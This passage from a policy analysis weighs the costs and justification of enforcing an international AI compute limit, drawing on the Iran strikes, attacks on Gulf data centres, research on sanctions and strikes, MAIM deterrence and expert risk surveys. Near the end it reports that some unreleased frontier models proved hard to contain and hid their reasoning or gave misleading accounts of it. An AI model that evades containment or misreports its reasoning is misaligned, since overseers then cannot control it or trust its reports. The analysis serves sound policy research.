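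On 4 December Iran's top security official said that its seven conditions for reopening the strait were not negotiable. Trump had said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume strikes once it had a new government, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*. American officials say the blockade has cost Iran more than $33 billion (International Business Times' *Trump's 'Ironclad' Blockade Has Cost Iran Over $33 Billion, U.S. Says* (2026)). Secretary of State Marco Rubio cited this economic pressure as a reason military action was unnecessary "at this stage" (Asharq Al-Awsat's *Rubio* (2026)). If pressure is enough now, it is fair to ask why it was not enough in February. But a blockade is itself an act of war, and this one affects about 90 million people.

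IAEA inspectors still rely on an estimate of 440.9 kg from 13 June 2025 and cannot establish the stock's present size, composition or location, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). They don't know exactly where the Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. In the latest quarter they inspected only the undamaged power station at Bushehr. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, insists that Iran is legally obliged to grant access (Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026)), and he is right. Iran refuses, citing security and an American offer of rewards for nuclear information, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). These reasons may be a pretext, but a government that has been bombed twice would probably have similar fears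 even if it had nothing to hide.

The strikes may still have prevented an Iranian bomb. Iran is not known to have built one, and without the attacks it might have done so by now, or it might have accepted new limits in 2025. Its opponents used sanctions, sabotage, assassination and bombing in overlapping periods, so the effects of each are hard to separate. One unfinished case is not enough to estimate how often strikes work, but it can disprove some general claims, such as that a hostile government will never keep to a verified limit, or that a limited first attack will stay limited.

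The attacks on Iran also showed that centrifuges are easier to destroy than the uranium they have already enriched. Inspectors lost track of that uranium, which created a temptation to attack again. An enforcer that bombed a data centre after training had finished could lose track of the model in the same way and would then face the same temptation. The problem would be worse for AI because model weights are so easy to copy.

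### Attacks on data centres in the Gulf

In March 2026 Iran's Revolutionary Guard struck commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. This was perhaps the first time a state had deliberately attacked data centres to weaken an enemy's military, according to a Guardian report cited in Dawn's *From battlefields to data centres* (2026). Amazon, which rents computing power to other companies, said drones directly hit two of its facilities in the Emirates and a strike near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it. The strikes cut off power, and water used to fight the fires did further damage.

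People in Dubai and Abu Dhabi could not pay for taxis, order food or check their bank balances on their phones. The ride-hailing company Careem and several banks and payment firms reported failures. Amazon warned that recovery would be slow and advised its customers to move their work to other regions. Companies that moved quickly restored their services before anyone repaired the buildings. Damaged transformers and cooling systems can take months to replace. Dawn reports that the data centres mainly supported civilian services such as banking and healthcare. It is unclear how long each service was down or whether any patients were harmed.

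Iran argued that the buildings were legitimate targets because they were "functional extensions of adversarial power", and published a list of other targets that included facilities of Microsoft, Google and Nvidia. The argument has some truth to it, because the American military used commercial AI systems to help choose targets in Iran, and a data centre that runs such a system contributes to the war. But Iran would have to show that each building contributed in this way, not just that its owner sells services to the Pentagon.

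An enforcer of a compute limit would be tempted by the same shortcut. Article XII permits parties to disable facilities that directly enable AI development, and a government could stretch this to cover any large data centre owned by a company that trains models. The bank customers in Dubai had even less connection to American targeting than a cooling technician has to a training run. An enforcer has to count the harm to such customers even if the strike kills nobody at the site.

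Backups make the problem worse. Cloud companies spread their customers' data across several sites so that a fire at one does not interrupt the service. In the Emirates, the strikes badly affected two of Amazon's three groups of data centres, which defeated much of this protection. An enforcer trying to destroy every copy of a model would have a reason to hit the backup sites too, and doing so would disable the buildings that hospitals and banks rely on in an emergency.

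A data centre used only to train one model would pose much less of this problem. If it also hosted civilian services, the enforcer could give a few days' warning so that hospitals could move their records, but the violator could move its model weights in the same time. Cutting off only the chips used for training would be better, if the operator or the host government would cooperate.

The attacks also show that retaliation can harm people outside the original dispute. The Emirates and Bahrain host American bases, but they had not launched the war, and their residents lost services because of a dispute over another country's uranium. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centres may increasingly attract adversaries who want to harm their rivals. For a country whose AI project had just been bombed, attacking data centres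 would be an obvious way to retaliate. An enforcer should therefore count the people who depend on its own and its allies' data centres among those it puts at risk.

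## Statistical studies and strategic models of strikes, sanctions and sabotage

The attacks on Iraq, Syria and Iran show what can happen when a government bombs a nuclear programme, but not how often each outcome follows. An enforcer needs at least a rough idea of how much risk a strike removes and how likely it is to start a war. Political scientists have looked for patterns in past strikes and sanctions. There is no such record for strikes on AI projects, so strategists rely on models and games.

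### When states attack nuclear programmes

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) collects the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a country attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. It finds that countries were more likely to do so when they had fought the target before, when the target was highly autocratic and when the two countries' foreign policy interests diverged.

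Fuhrmann and Kreps estimated the effect of past violent conflict at 2.845 in their statistical model, with a standard error of 1.006. Researchers who reran the analysis in 2020 got the same result. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so the effect is fairly clearly positive, but its size is uncertain.

Fuhrmann and Kreps also concluded that the prospect of retaliation does not deter states from attacking, and they found little sign that fear of condemnation does. This is surprising, because Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes several governments that held back for these reasons. India's prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s but called it off at the last minute, partly because officials feared condemnation. The United States decided against bombing China's nuclear facilities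 partly because of the military consequences. Part of the explanation may be that the data include attacks that governments planned and then abandoned, even if they abandoned them for fear of war.

None of the three factors measures how advanced or dangerous the nuclear programme is. Fuhrmann considers it unthinkable that the United States would have attacked Britain's nuclear facilities in the early 1950s. If governments enforced a compute limit in the same way, selective enforcement would be the norm. Article XII, which requires no vote, would not correct this bias.

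*Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2012) considered an attack on Iran less likely than the press suggested, because Israel and Iran had never fought each other directly. The forecast was wrong, since Israel attacked in 2025, but it did so only after the two had exchanged fire in 2024, which supports the importance the paper gave to past fighting.

### Whether strikes delay a weapon

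The same two researchers examined the results of 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. The peacetime attacks seem to have caused modest delays. Wartime attacks were less effective, often because the attackers missed or did not know where the important facilities were.

Fuhrmann and Kreps count only two peacetime strikes in that period, Israel's raids on Osirak and al-Kibar. Even if both succeeded, that would prove little, because a method that works only 22% of the time would succeed twice in a row about one time in 20. Researchers also disagree about whether the Osirak raid delayed an Iraqi bomb at all, so only al-Kibar is a fairly clear success.

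The two raids had unusual advantages because Iraq and Syria had each concentrated their work at one site and depended on foreign help. After the Osirak raid, France refused to keep supplying Iraq's programme. Iran, by contrast, had spread out its facilities and had enough trained people to rebuild them. The Belfer Center similarly advises distinguishing an attack on a single research reactor from one on a country that is mastering every stage of making nuclear fuel.

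A country with one large cluster of imported chips is more like Syria, if the treaty stops it from buying replacements. A country that designs and makes its own chips is more like Iran. A strike would therefore probably delay AI development the least in the United States and China.

In the nuclear cases, the strikes that caused a delay came well before the target was close to a bomb, when international law gives an attacker the least support. An enforcer of an AI treaty who acts before training ends would face the same conflict between effectiveness and legal support.

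The record of strikes that took place also understates the risk of escalation from attacking a country that can hit back hard. Neither Osirak nor al-Kibar led to a war, but governments called off some of the strikes most likely to start one. Fuhrmann thinks a raid on Kahuta, for example, might well have led to war between India and Pakistan.

### How often sanctions succeed

The best-known estimate of how often sanctions succeed comes from the economists Gary Hufbauer and Jeffrey Schott and their colleagues. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *The Sanctions Dud*, they counted 40 successes in 115 cases between 1914 and 1990, or about a third. They gave each case two scores, each from one to four, for how far the target gave in and how much the sanctions contributed, and counted the case as a success if the two scores multiplied to nine or more.

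*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) extended the work to 174 case studies. The success rate was still about a third overall, but about half when the sanctions aimed at a modest policy change. Giving up an advanced AI programme would not be a modest change for most governments.

The political scientist Robert Pape rechecked the 40 successes and accepted only five, which reduces the success rate to about 4%. He thought force had settled 18 of the others. He rejected most of the rest either because he found no evidence that the target had made the concession or because he did not think the case involved economic sanctions.

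Much of this disagreement arises because people are asking different questions. Pape's stricter count is better for judging whether sanctions can replace force, but judging whether they are worth using at all means also counting cases in which they helped other pressure to work. The average also includes sanctions that nobody expected to succeed. In an essay for Cato Unbound, one of the researchers behind the larger count gives the example of Ronald Reagan's symbolic sanctions on the Soviet Union after it shot down a Korean airliner in 1983.

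Both counts leave out the governments that gave in before anyone imposed sanctions. The political scientist Nicholas Miller studies these cases in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), using worldwide data from 1950 to 2000 and the histories of South Korea's and Taiwan's nuclear programmes. He argues that American sanctions became a credible threat in the late 1970s, when Congress wrote them into law, and that they have since deterred other countries from starting weapons programmes but failed to stop those already under way.

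Miller attributes the poor visible record of sanctions to a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the cases people observe are not typical. Suppose 100 governments are thinking of building a bomb. The threat of sanctions deters the 80 that depend most on American trade and protection. The other 20 go ahead, and sanctions stop only one of them. The success rate among the 20 sanctioned countries is 5%, although the policy has stopped 81 of the 100 governments.

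The effect of sanctions is hard to measure because nobody can observe a programme that never began. Supplier countries also tightened their controls on nuclear exports in the 1970s, so sanctions may not explain all of the decline. But Miller's explanation fits the fact that the countries facing sanctions have mostly been isolated ones with little to lose. Miller adds an exception in *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*: a credible threat can also stop a programme already under way if the country depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of sanctions.

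This is encouraging for a compute limit, since most countries can't make advanced AI chips and depend on the few that can. A treaty that announced its sanctions in advance could deter most of these dependent countries without imposing any. The threat would have much less effect on China, which is building its own chip industry, or on the United States. It also works only if compliance brings relief. Miller (2019) recommends making relief prompt and meaningful, and not withholding it over unrelated disputes. The American sanctions on Iran in 2018 give other governments a reason to doubt promises of relief.

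### Deaths associated with sanctions

Sanctions can kill people even when they fail to achieve their aims. Using data on 152 countries from 1971 to 2021, *Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality* (Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot, 2025) estimates that sanctions imposed by the United States or the European Union without the United Nations caused about 564,000 deaths a year between 2012 and 2021 (95% CI: 368,000 to 761,000). That is more than five times the average annual number of battle deaths in the same period. Children under five accounted for about half of the deaths the paper attributes to sanctions of all kinds since 1970.

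Countries under sanctions are often poor, badly governed or at war, so their death rates might have risen anyway. Rodríguez and colleagues tried to allow for this by giving more weight to unsanctioned countries that resembled the sanctioned ones. They also checked for earlier differences in trend, and found that death rates had not begun to diverge before the sanctions. Finally, they used countries' votes at the UN to predict who would face sanctions, on the assumption that such votes do not themselves affect health. That assumption may be wrong, because a government that often votes against Washington may also run its economy badly, but most of the results held when they controlled for economic policy.

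Infant mortality was about 6% higher in the first three years of economic sanctions and about 10% higher from the seventh year on. So sanctions that an enforcer keeps in place because they are milder than force may do more harm the longer they last.

Rodríguez and colleagues found no statistically significant effect for UN sanctions. They suggest that public scrutiny at the UN may make these sanctions less harmful, but warn that their data cannot rule out a substantial effect. If they are right about scrutiny, that is a reason for a treaty to have a council approve sanctions rather than leave them to individual members.

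Iran does not fit the pattern neatly. In *Life expectancy is a late signal of sanctions-related harm*, Majdzadeh (2026) notes that Iran has been under some of the longest and heaviest sanctions in the world without a clear break in its life expectancy. He doesn't conclude that sanctions did no harm, and a study he worked on found repeated problems with the price and supply of medicines, which families and the health system may have partly absorbed.

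Rodríguez and colleagues' average is roughly an extra 0.02% of the population dying each year. In a country of 50 million people, that would be 10,000 deaths a year, many more than a strike on one isolated data centre would be likely to cause if no war followed. Refusing to sell a country AI chips is much narrower than most of the sanctions they studied, and there is little reason to expect it to kill nearly as many people.

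### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, describes a strategy that would threaten AI projects without any treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI at the time.

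The strategic models start with what a government would fear if a rival came close to superintelligence. The rival could lose control of it, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and use it to dominate everyone else. Either danger gives the threatened government a reason to stop the project, whether or not that government has signed a treaty.

To do so, the government must be able to see the project and then damage it. Hendrycks and colleagues think seeing it is fairly easy, since large data centres are visible from space and most AI companies are poorly protected against spies. For damaging it, they describe an escalation ladder that runs from espionage through secret sabotage of training, open cyberattacks, and physical attacks on data centres or power plants to wider hostilities. They expect sabotage to make physical attacks unnecessary in most cases.

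The rival must also be unable to protect itself. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that putting a huge data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal employees could still get at it, and an enemy could sabotage it during construction. A government that understands this should expect to lose its project before benefiting from it, and so should not start. Hendrycks and colleagues believe the great powers are already in this position and only need to recognise it.

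How reliable would the threat have to be? Suppose a government values winning the race at 100 points and would lose 20 if a rival wrecked its project. Racing is then worthwhile unless the chance of being stopped is above 83%:

*100 ÷ (100 + 20) ≈ 83%*

To stop the project, the rival has to notice it in time, decide to act and succeed. If these steps are equally likely, each needs a probability of about 94%, since 0.94 × 0.94 × 0.94 is about 0.83. If the rival threatens a wider war in which the government would lose 500 points, a 17% chance of being stopped is enough to deter it. So a threat of sabotage alone has to be very reliable, and a less reliable threat deters only if it would do much more harm. These numbers are invented, but the trade-off applies to any treaty that relies on deterrence, including the draft by Scher and colleagues.

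MAIM relies on each state's interest in not being dominated or destroyed, which makes it easier to start than a treaty but harder to justify. Any rival that considers a project an unacceptable risk may attack it without showing that the project broke a rule the target had accepted. One of the two fears behind the threat is that a rival will become too powerful, and that fear is not a just cause for an attack. The attacker also doesn't promise to keep its own AI projects below a limit.

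### Objections to deterrence by sabotage

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments may not detect a project in time to act. Counting chips and data centres can miss a breakthrough in algorithms, and a government that knows it might miss one may attack too early. Hendrycks and colleagues answer in part that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections, so they need not depend on spies. They also hope AI systems could one day inspect a rival's code and report only whether it breaks the rules.

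A second objection is that nobody has said which projects are forbidden. David Abecassis, a lead author of the draft treaty, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that deterrence needs clearer and earlier red lines. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people. But companies already use AI for much of their research, so the change could be gradual and hard to see from outside. A numerical compute limit is cruder but clearer to both sides.

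Dispersed training is a more serious problem for an attacker than underground data centres. If developers can train a model across many ordinary data centres, an attacker has to hit more places and will disrupt more hospitals and banks. Hendrycks and colleagues' arguments against underground sites don't address this problem. They suggest that AI inspectors could help if training becomes less centralised, but the inspectors would need the rival's cooperation.

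The danger of escalation is the most important moral objection to the threat. A government deterred by nuclear weapons only has to refrain from attacking, but under MAIM somebody has to attack first if the threat fails, and the target may well have nuclear weapons. Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, warned in March 2025 that the strategy could make conflict more likely. Hendrycks and colleagues propose explaining the escalation ladder in advance, building data centres far from cities and preferring cyberattacks to bombs. These measures would reduce deaths from a single attack, but a government that believes its survival depends on an AI project may still retaliate.

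Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered their critics later that year in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, arguing that deterrence can work without being perfect and that the alternatives are worse. They have a point about a world with no treaty, where governments may sabotage each other whether or not anyone recommends it. But inspections, advance warnings and a promise not to fortify data centres all require rivals to cooperate. A version of MAIM stable enough to be safe would be much like an arms control agreement, and states might do better to negotiate one openly.

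### Whether a treaty would need force

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion from similar premises. They accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. They argue that racing would then be extremely dangerous even for the leading country. Its rivals might attack before it finished, it might lose control of the system, and the few people in charge of a working system could overthrow their own democracy.

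Katzke and Futerman argue that if governments see these dangers, they face a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. The next table uses their numbers but swaps the two outcomes in which only one side holds back. As printed in their paper, those outcomes would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival did. The first number in each cell is the value to you and the second is the value to your rival.

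| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| You hold back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| You race | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If *p* is the chance that your rival holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* to you and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is therefore better whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%. Even far from perfect inspectors could give each side that much confidence, and Katzke and Futerman conclude that a treaty would seldom need forcible enforcement. They reject Yudkowsky's view that members must be ready to bomb a rogue data centre, because they think fear of the conflict a race would cause may be enough to deter one.

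The result depends heavily on the value of racing alone. If racing alone is worth 9 instead of 2, holding back makes sense only if you are at least 50% sure that your rival will hold back too. If it is worth more than 10, you do better by racing whatever your rival does, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides race although both would prefer that neither did.

Katzke and Futerman give an example of how this could go wrong, in which American leaders see a 10% chance that they would lose control of a superintelligence if they built one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. If they consider Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, they will build it. A treaty would change their decision only if it reduced the chance of China building one to below 10%. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect that officials in a race might accept a double-digit risk of losing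 control to avoid falling behind.

*The Manhattan Trap* is therefore a good argument against building a treaty around air strikes, at least among governments that believe the warnings. It applies less well to a government that thinks the danger is tiny and the prize enormous. Such a government is the most likely to break the limit, and the most likely to see a strike as plain aggression, since it does not believe it was endangering anyone.

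### Wargames and models of an AI race

Katzke and Futerman cite work by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, who in 2024 drew lessons from 43 sessions of a wargame called *Intelligence Rising*. Players act as governments and AI companies and choose policies as AI grows more powerful. Teams regularly turned to direct military conflict when they were falling behind. Gruetzemacher and colleagues explain that other states may see the winner's AI as a threat to their existence if no treaty protects their autonomy afterwards.

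In *Modelling the Geopolitics of AI Development* (2025), Alex Amadori and colleagues reason through what great powers would do if AI could automate research and no agreement restrained them. They expect a race that ends in one of three ways: one country dominates the world, a country that is falling behind attacks first, or someone loses control of the AI.

Neither work gives a usable probability of war. Players in a game risk nothing by attacking, and the people who run the game decide how powerful AI becomes. Amadori and colleagues' endings follow largely from their assumption that AI will bring overwhelming military power. But both works suggest that governments are most likely to attack when they expect a rival to win everything, which is another reason to offer acceptable terms first.

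### When delay is worth its cost

In most cases a strike only delays AI development, because it leaves behind the algorithms, most of the people who know how to use them, and any copies of the model's weights. Researchers have often published the algorithms or carried them from one company to another. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that any AI company could keep its weights safe from a superpower, so a rival may already have a copy. Once weights are public, nobody can recall them.

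A delay has some value even if nobody uses the extra time. Postponing a 1% chance of everyone's death by six months adds an expected 40 million years of life across eight billion people, roughly as many as saving a million people who each have 40 years left to live. But the delay would also hold back any medicines the project might have led to, and it would not make the eventual model any safer.

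Delay is worth much more if researchers use it to reduce the danger. Suppose that each year of delay lets them remove 5% of the remaining risk from a project that has a 1% chance of killing everyone. As before, a major war would kill 500 million people, and deaths the enforcer causes count twenty times over. If the strike itself kills few people, the highest acceptable chance of war is roughly as follows:

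| Length of delay | Share of the risk removed | Highest acceptable chance of war |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six months | 2.5% | 0.02% |
| Two years | 10% | 0.08% |
| Ten years | 40% | 0.32% |

Bombing alone is unlikely to delay a major power's AI programme by ten years. A treaty that also cut off the violator's supply of new chips might achieve that delay if the country can't make its own, just as France's refusal to resupply Iraq added to the effect of the Osirak raid. To justify a strike, an enforcer without control over the chip supply, or without a plan for making AI safer during the delay, would have to be almost certain that the strike would not start a war.

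## What surveys and forecasts say about the risk and about enforcement

Most of the calculations so far have assumed that a project has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. In surveys, experts' estimates of the chance that AI will cause one range from 0% to 100%.

### Estimates of the risk

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Of these, 1,321 estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, and the mean was higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very large numbers. Kauk (2026) calculates in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90% of the answers range from 0% to 70%.

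About one in seven of the invited researchers took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined because he thought many of the questions took the doomsayers' point of view, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. For some questions, respondents had to assume that machines will eventually outperform people at every task. This objection applies to the finding Scher and colleagues cite, that 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, but not to the 5% median, which came from a question without that assumption.

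The Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on the same subject in 2022. Rose Hadshar counts 89 specialists and 80 superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events, as participants. They could earn money by persuading one another, but few changed their minds, according to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The table gives their median forecasts, as reported in Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*, alongside results from the 2023 survey and a newer panel.

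| Who answered | Outcome | Median estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, with no date | 5% |
| AI specialists, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI specialists, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 2.1% |
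| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is slow | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 10% |

Neither group in the tournament is clearly more trustworthy. About 42% of the specialists had attended meetings of the effective altruism movement, where fear of AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. But the superforecasters had given AI only about a 2% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did, while the specialists had given it about 9%. When the institute checked these short-term forecasts in 2025, it found no clear link between a person's accuracy and how likely they thought extinction was.

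The panel in the last two rows answered in May and June 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, and the median expert gave a 1% chance that AI kills over 10% of people by that year. The same experts gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause a disaster that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage.

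The slow scenario already looks too slow for mental work. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. An Anthropic mathematician has since proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, with an unreleased AI model. This makes the 10% figure more relevant than the 2% figure, though skill at mathematics is not in itself evidence that a model will kill anybody.

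Other surveys use similar words for different things. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged each of 24 AI risks more than 5% likely to have catastrophic outcomes, even with practical safeguards. The five risks above 10% include environmental harm and inequality, which nobody proposes to prevent by attacking data centres. Survey results depend as much on who responds as on the wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median audience member at a Harvard event on AI and extinction put the risk at 40–60% before the discussion began.

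A government might also ask an AI system for its opinion. Kauk asked 241 language models the 2023 question, and their median answer was 10%. The models' answers probably came from published surveys and other human writing, so a government that cited both the surveys and the models' answers would count some of the same opinions twice.

### Why a general forecast is not the risk of one project

To apply the proportionality test, an enforcer needs to know *p*, the chance that a particular project will cause a catastrophe. But the survey questions are about all AI, over many decades or with no specified period.

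A survey estimate of 10% for the overall risk does not show how dangerous any one project is. If the risk comes from 20 equally dangerous projects that could each go wrong independently, each has about a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and stopping one lowers the overall risk to about 9.5%. If all 20 instead use the same methods, and there is a 10% chance that those methods are fatal, each project has the full 10% chance, but stopping one does not lower the overall risk because the other 19 would still cause the catastrophe. An enforcer who takes 10% as the danger from one project could therefore overstate it by a factor of 20 in the first case. In the second case the figure would be correct, but only an agreement that stops every such project would remove the risk.

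The estimates also cover different outcomes. The panel's 10% is the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of the population, so treating it as a 10% chance of eight billion deaths could overstate the expected deaths almost tenfold. The 2023 question includes disempowerment, which might leave most people alive.

It can also be a mistake to treat a low forecast as evidence that enforcement is unnecessary. In the 2026 panel, some of those who doubted that AI would kill so many people expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first. If those rules include enforcement, their low forecasts partly depend on it.

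Nobody calculates these numbers from a well-tested theory. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, argues that researchers lack clear frameworks for thinking about what will happen if AI systems keep designing better ones. General forecasts are still useful for deciding whether to negotiate a treaty, since a treaty, like the forecasts, would cover all AI over decades. The eight-percentage-point gap by 2100 between the panel's rapid and slow scenarios is a rough guide to what slowing AI down everywhere might be worth, but it can't be used to estimate the value of a single air raid.

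### Acting when experts disagree

Longer discussion doesn't necessarily lead people to agree about AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 participants who disagreed about that risk. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Neither group changed its estimate much, though part of their dispute was about timing, since both saw a substantial chance of serious harm from AI over the next thousand years.

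An enforcer could average the two estimates, but the result depends on the type of average. The simple average is about 10%, while the geometric mean (the square root of their product) is about 1.5%. The next table is calculated as if these figures applied to a single project and a strike would remove a tenth of the risk. As before, a war would kill 500 million people, and each death the enforcer causes counts as twenty.

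| Estimate used | Chance of catastrophe | Highest acceptable chance of war |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sceptical group | 0.12% | 0.01% |
| Geometric mean | 1.5% | 0.12% |
| Simple average | 10% | 0.8% |
| Concerned group | 20% | 1.6% |

The simple average makes sense if each group is equally likely to be right, but it depends almost entirely on the higher estimate. If the concerned group doubled its estimate to 40%, the average would nearly double, while dividing the sceptics' estimate by ten would hardly change it. Governments would therefore have a reason to exaggerate the risk if they knew an enforcer would use this method.

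Another answer is to be cautious. Scher and colleagues note that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely than 10% and would be far less deadly than extinction. National security officials seem to share some of this concern. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 100 practitioners, and most put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they personally found acceptable. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a halt, supported the survey.

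Caution also applies to air raids because they could start a war, so it supports a low cap and early inspections more strongly than it supports bombing.

The third possibility is to require a case that most reasonable governments could accept, including those that doubt AI will cause extinction. Rawls similarly argued that states should justify coercion with reasons their citizens could reasonably be expected to accept. Requiring every government to agree would go too far, since a government with its own secret project has an interest in remaining unconvinced. Sceptics could still be persuaded, because someone who gives AI in general a 0.12% chance of causing a catastrophe may give a much higher figure for a particular model that has already escaped its developers' control. Requiring a case that sceptics could accept would therefore push the enforcer to find evidence about the project it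 wants to stop.

That seems the best standard for force that will kill people, though it would be too strict for withholding chips.

If a treaty fixes the cap in advance, governments don't have to agree on the risk, *p*, to accept it. One may accept the cap because it fears extinction, and another because it fears a rival's military lead. Their inspectors can check compliance by counting chips. But agreeing on a cap doesn't settle what members may do to a government that exceeds it, because a breach can be harmless.

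Governments could narrow the remaining disagreement by agreeing beforehand what evidence would justify force, such as a model that resists being switched off. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests surveying American and Chinese experts on the risks and the best remedies. It predicts contradictory answers and no clear majority at first, with views converging as the risks become more apparent, though by then it may be too late to act.

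### Warnings from inside the laboratories

People who work on the most advanced models have information that outside forecasters lack. Evan Hubinger, who leads tests of whether Anthropic's models pursue the goals their developers intend, said in September 2026 that the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was above 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe, according to *Who Can Say No?* (2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the risk of extinction at 10% or more, as reported in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

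*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) lists higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50%, with no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These people chose to speak, so we can't tell from their answers what a typical colleague thinks.

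*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) has wider support. The statement, signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, asks the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. It does not call for an immediate halt or mention force.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published in Axios that November, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. In internal tests, these models had proved difficult or impossible to contain, and some had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading account of it. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted companies to stop training new models.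 OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so harmed its own interests.

This is better evidence for an enforcer than a general survey because it concerns particular models. It is also consistent with the 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because unreleased models were behind that hack. But the sources are anonymous, and "many employees" could be a small share of the staff. A model can also be too dangerous to release to the public without being about to cause a catastrophe inside the company.

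The report is also about American companies. If China bombed an OpenAI data centre because of claims from two dozen unnamed sources, hardly anyone outside China would think the attack justified. Americans should judge a leak from a Chinese laboratory by the same standard. Such a leak would justify demanding an inspection and asking the company's own government to pause the training. The US government can already pause training at Anthropic or OpenAI without attacking anyone, so a government that takes these warnings seriously should start with the companies in its own country.

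### Public opinion on limits and on force

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly. In five national polls in 2026, between 55% and 77% of adults said that it was moving too fast or should slow down (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). About eight in ten consider it very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half say this about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). In a poll reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it, so support for a slowdown doesn't imply support for a total ban.

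In a 2024 University of Maryland survey, about three-quarters of Americans favoured working with other countries to create an international agency to regulate large AI projects. The question didn't mention any drawbacks, and support might fall if respondents were told that the agency would close American data centres or that enforcing its rules might start a war.

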